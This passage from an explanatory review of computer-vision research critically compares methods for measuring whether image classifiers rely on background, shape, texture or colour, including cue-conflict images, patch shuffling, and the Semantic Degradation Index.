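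The finding also doesn't extend to adversarial training in general. Five or six networks out of ten is about what chance would produce, and in another set of wider ResNets, some l-infinity networks had smaller gaps than the ordinary one. The theory doesn't explain why a gap would shrink. Xiao and colleagues report only that adversarial training did not help reduce the background gap, which is consistent with either result.

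### The minimum evidence for reliance

To claim that a classifier relies on water to recognise ducks, an experimenter should have two results from the same photographs:

- Perturbing the water lowers accuracy more than perturbing matched control regions, at equal area and measured l2 size, and the 95% interval for the excess excludes zero.
- Replacing the water with surroundings typical of other classes lowers accuracy more than replacing it with water from other photographs of ducks.

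The replacement result is stronger evidence, because both versions suffer similar damage and differ mainly in the information in the background. Without that result, an excess drop under noise supports only the claim that the classifier is sensitive to the water. If the feature is part of the duck, the experimenter must also show that people can still name the bird.

The claim should be limited to the classifier and the classes tested. Showing that a classifier does not rely on water takes more work. The experimenter also has to replace the water together with other features that could identify the duck, and find that the loss from replacing them together is no greater than the control's.

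## Comparing reliance on shape, texture and colour

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) argued that convolutional networks rely mostly on texture. Researchers have disagreed since then about whether image classifiers rely more on shape or on texture. Later studies removed one feature at a time from ordinary photographs and measured the loss of accuracy, but reached opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement arises because removing shape requires a different operation from removing texture, and there is no agreed way to make the two operations equally strong.

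### Which cue wins

The claim about texture is based on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Geirhos and colleagues took 160 photographs of objects in 16 categories and 48 texture images, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles. They used style transfer to combine a photograph with a texture image, keeping the contours of the first and adding the local patterns of the second. One of the 1,280 results was a cat covered in elephant skin, which a ResNet-50 classified as an Indian elephant.

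Geirhos and colleagues scored only the answers that matched either the image's shape or its texture. Of these, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of the ResNet-50's. For three other convolutional networks, the share ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. The networks' bias toward texture came from the training data, not the architecture, since 81% of answers matched the shape when a ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings.

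A cue-conflict test measures which cue a classifier follows when shape and texture disagree, whereas reliance concerns ordinary photographs, where they agree. Suppose shape adds 4 to the logit of the class it indicates and texture adds 5. If a drake is covered in elephant skin, "elephant" beats "drake" by 5 to 4, so the classifier follows texture whenever the two conflict. But removing the texture from an ordinary photograph of a drake leaves 4 for "drake" and 0 for every other class, so the classifier is still correct without texture.

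The images may also measure preference poorly. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues point out that the texture often covers the background as well as the object, so the texture class fills a larger area, and that the texture also carries colours and bits of contour. They add that people answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

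In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. People named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Their preference for shape may therefore be partly because they couldn't identify some of the textures.

The score is the share of shape answers among all answers that name either the shape or the texture, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers the network may give. Kim and colleagues found that when convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet label, they named the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%, on average. When the networks could choose only from the benchmark's categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. On these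 averages, changing the list of labels alone would raise the score from 16% to 40%.

### Why the operations have no common scale

Shape, texture and colour share the same pixels, so an experimenter can't mask them separately or find a control region without them. Each therefore needs its own operation. To disrupt shape, the experimenter can shuffle patches, as described earlier, or use grid distortion, which stretches the picture unevenly. Blurring weakens texture by averaging neighbouring pixels, and converting the image to greyscale removes colour.

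The settings of these operations aren't comparable. A blur has a width in pixels, shuffling has a number of patches, and greyscale conversion has no strength setting. The experimenter could match the l2 sizes of blurring and shuffling, but this would not make them equally damaging, as explained earlier.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* by moving a whole photograph five pixels sideways. This changes nearly every pixel value but not the category. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 and those five pixels apart have a correlation of 0.8, the l2 size of the shift is about 61 on a 224 by 224 image, the same as noise at σ = 0.16. Measures that compare edges at the same positions before and after the shift also fall sharply, although every contour is intact.

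### Accuracy after removing one feature

Burgert and colleagues used ordinary photographs to measure how much classifiers rely on shape, texture and colour. They shuffled patches in a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt global shape, such as a duck's outline, and in a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the form of its bill. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, a blur that averages only nearby pixels of similar colour and so preserves strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale.

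They checked on 800 photographs that the operations for shape and texture mainly reduced the feature they were meant to reduce, using two measures of fine detail for texture and two comparisons of edges for shape. An unchanged photograph scores 1 on each. The bilateral filter left an average of 0.52 for texture and 0.80 for shape, while 6 by 6 patch shuffling left 1.00 and 0.18. The 1.00 doesn't establish that shuffling left texture unchanged, because the texture measures can't exceed 1 and so wouldn't show any fine detail added by the borders between shuffled patches.

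Drawing the borders onto unshuffled photographs shows how much harm the borders do by themselves. The results below are for a ResNet-50 with basic training. Retained accuracy is accuracy on the changed photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Grid | Retained accuracy with borders only | Retained accuracy with shuffled patches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| 4 by 4 | 80.9% | 54.8% |
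| 8 by 8 | 54.0% | 6.9% |

Borders alone lower accuracy considerably, partly because they interrupt some contours, but shuffling lowers it much more. Simply subtracting one column from the other gives a difference of 26 points for the 4 by 4 grid and 47 for the 8 by 8 grid. For comparison, the texture filter lowered the same network's accuracy by about 20 points.

The main test used 50 photographs in each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Twenty people also took part, each seeing one version of every photograph for a fifth of a second. The table gives the retained accuracy of people and some of the networks.

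| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

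Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. They also conclude that modern training can greatly reduce this reliance on local shape. Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 88% lost more accuracy from 6 by 6 shuffling than from the texture filter. Zebra and corn were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

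The exact figures depend on the scoring rule. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. Taking the most probable category as the network's answer instead raises the basic ResNet-50's figure for 6 by 6 shuffling from 28% to 36%, but doesn't change the ranking.

The choice of grid matters more. The basic ResNet-50 lost slightly less accuracy from shuffling than from the texture filter with a 3 by 3 grid, but far more with a 6 by 6 grid. Burgert and colleagues attribute the difference to global and local shape, but the finer grid also disrupts the picture more, since it cuts it into four times as many pieces. A stronger texture filter might have produced a different ranking.

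They also trained ResNet-50s on medical images and on satellite and aerial photographs. The medical networks depended more on colour than networks for everyday photographs did, and the satellite and aerial networks depended more on texture. That seems plausible, since colour matters in diagnosing skin lesions, and many types of land look like repeating patterns from above. These differences mean that results for ImageNet don't carry over to networks trained for other tasks.

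### The Semantic Degradation Index

Jiang and colleagues argue that these losses of accuracy mix two things: how far the network relies on a feature, and how much information about the category the operation removed. Their remedy is to compare operations at settings that remove similar amounts of category information, which they estimate with the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI). They follow the same design of 800 photographs in 16 categories, and compute the index as follows:

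1. Describe each photograph by a long list of numbers from a wavelet analysis, which records how much detail there is at each scale and orientation in different parts of the picture. No neural network is involved.
2. Reduce each list to at most 512 numbers, then find up to 15 weighted sums of them that best separate the 16 categories. This step uses only the clean photographs.
3. Plot each clean photograph as a point, using these weighted sums as coordinates. Let S_B be the sum, over all photographs, of the squared distance from the photograph's category average to the overall average. Let S_W be the sum of the squared distances from each photograph to its own category average.
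4. Compute J = S_B/S_W, which is large when the categories form tight, well-separated clusters.
5. Apply an operation to every photograph and compute J again, with the same weighted sums as before.

The index is then

SDI = 1 − J_changed / J_clean

If J falls from 2 to 1.2, the SDI is 0.4. An operation that leaves the categories as well separated as before has an SDI of 0.

Jiang and colleagues computed the SDI and the retained accuracy for many settings of Gaussian blur and grid distortion, then compared the two operations where their SDI values overlapped. They chose distortion over shuffling because shuffling creates artificial borders and can mix parts of the object with the background. The table shows retained accuracy at one representative setting of each operation, before matching their SDI values.

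| Network | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% | 87.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% | 89.8% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% | 94.1% |
| Inception-V3 | 66.5% | 70.0% | 90.4% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% | 95.4% |
| Average of these five | 68.3% | 72.3% | 91.5% |
| Average of five transformers | 83.6% | 84.2% | 96.1% |

When blur and distortion were matched on SDI, all five convolutional networks retained less accuracy under blur. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, whereas Burgert and colleagues conclude the reverse.

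Matching explains only part of the reversal. In the table, blur already reduces accuracy more than distortion for four of the five networks, and matching changes the order only for EfficientNet. Most of the difference from the earlier study must therefore come from the operations or their settings.

Both operations differ from the earlier ones in ways that favour the new conclusion. Gaussian blur is harsher than the bilateral filter. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the blur used in the table preserves 0.35 of the texture and 0.66 of the shape, while the filter preserves 0.52 and 0.80. Some of the damage from blurring may therefore be due to loss of shape.

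Grid distortion probably damages local shape less than shuffling patches does. It bends a duck's bill, while shuffling may cut the bill in two and put the halves in opposite corners. A ResNet-50 that relied on local shape could lose most of its accuracy under shuffling and much less under distortion, so both sets of results could be true of the same network.

### How far to trust the index

Jiang and colleagues say their conclusion holds only for the operations, networks, photographs and reference features they used. The index also has more specific weaknesses.

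One problem is that the weighted sums were fitted to the same 800 photographs used to measure J. With up to 512 numbers per photograph, some combinations will separate the categories by chance. By a rough calculation, if the 512 numbers were random, J would be about 1.9 on the photographs used for fitting but only about 0.02 on new ones. An operation could therefore raise the SDI just by disturbing these chance patterns, without removing any real information about the category. Fitting the weighted sums on one set of photographs and measuring J on another would solve this.

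The five-pixel shift would be a good test of the index, because a trustworthy index should be close to 0 for shifted photographs. The wavelet numbers depend on where detail is as well as how much there is, so shifting the picture may change them. If the index isn't close to 0, it probably also overstates the damage done by grid distortion, which moves parts of the picture around. Matching would then pair each blur with a distortion that removes less category information, and this alone could make networks look more dependent on texture.

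The same example weakens the evidence that distortion removes shape. Jiang and colleagues report that distortion reduces one edge measure to 0.015 of its original value. But that measure compares edges at the same positions, like the measures that fell when they moved a photograph by five pixels, so it could fall even if the shape remains. Asking people to name objects in the distorted photographs would be more informative.

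An index built from wavelets may also miss information that a neural network can use. Because the projection is fixed, the SDI counts information about the category as lost if blurring preserves it but moves it into other combinations of the wavelet numbers. A new model might still be able to use that information, as in the earlier retraining experiments. Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, which suggests that the exact formula isn't crucial. But if those measures start from the same wavelet numbers, they don't test the choice of features.

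Even with a perfect index, whether to match depends on the question. Suppose texture carries more information about the category than shape does in ordinary photographs, and a classifier relies on texture for that reason. Removing all the texture should then reduce accuracy more than removing all the shape. This is a real difference in reliance, but matching by SDI excludes it by design. The matched comparison shows whether removing one feature reduces accuracy more than removing the other for the same loss of category information. The choice resembles the earlier one between matching noise by σ and matching it by l2 size.

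### Showing one cue at a time

Kim and colleagues avoid the problem of matching removals by showing networks only one cue. Their shape images are white contours on black, and their texture images are rearranged patches from inside an object. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberry. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly, so the cues are much clearer than in the cue-conflict images.

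A network's score is the average of 1 divided by the rank it gives the correct label among all its labels. First place counts as 1, second as 0.5 and hundredth as 0.01. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so it recognised the two about equally well.

Results for adversarially trained networks show that a ratio can be misleading. Adversarially training a ResNet-50 at an l2 limit of 3 raised its share of shape answers on cue-conflict images from 22% to 69%, but its scores for shape and texture on the separate images both fell to about 0.50. The training had not made the network better at recognising shapes.

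These scores measure whether a cue is enough for recognition on its own, not whether accuracy on ordinary photographs depends on it. The comparison between shape and texture also depends on the categories, because the shape images and texture images show different objects. When Kim and colleagues used categories without a distinctive shape or texture, their test no longer detected the increase in shape preference they expected from certain kinds of training.

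Kim and colleagues also checked Burgert and colleagues' benchmark against their expectations. It showed no significant change after two kinds of training that should favour shape, and training designed to promote shape did not produce the expected preference for shape. They take this as a fault in the benchmark, which is possible, but their conclusion assumes that the training worked as intended. As with training on noise, the training may also have made networks more tolerant of damage in general, which could hide a change in reliance.

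### Points of agreement

Burgert and colleagues agree with Jiang and colleagues that cue-conflict images measure preference, not reliance. Other work supports distinguishing a preference for shape from the ability to use it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested how well 86 networks recognise the overall arrangement of an object's parts, and found that scores on shape-versus-texture tests didn't fully explain the differences between networks. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), several transformers retained information that separates objects from their backgrounds when the researchers randomised the textures. The researchers conclude that shape is sufficient for this task, but not that the networks never use texture.

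The finding that colour matters least for ImageNet networks also holds despite the dispute. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, greyscale reduced accuracy less than blur or distortion did for all ten networks. In the earlier study, it reduced every network's accuracy less than the texture filter or 6 by 6 shuffling did. This comparison doesn't need matched strengths in the same way, because greyscale removes colour completely, while the other operations only weaken the features they target. If removing all colour reduces accuracy less than removing some texture, a stronger texture filter could only widen the gap.

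Comparisons between networks are also more reliable than comparisons between features, because every network receives the same changed photographs. Both studies found that transformers generally tolerate these operations better than older convolutional networks do. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of this tolerance may come from training on similar distortions.

The evidence doesn't yet settle whether convolutional networks rely more on shape or on texture. The most useful next experiment would measure patch shuffling, grid distortion, Gaussian blur and the bilateral filter with the same index (SDI), fitted on separate photographs, and plot retained accuracy for the same networks. If shuffling and distortion still gave different results at equal SDI, the dispute would be about what counts as shape. Part of the dispute may already be about this, since Geirhos and colleagues counted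 a mass of small bottles as a texture, while a network that recognises each bottle by its outline is using what Burgert and colleagues call local shape.
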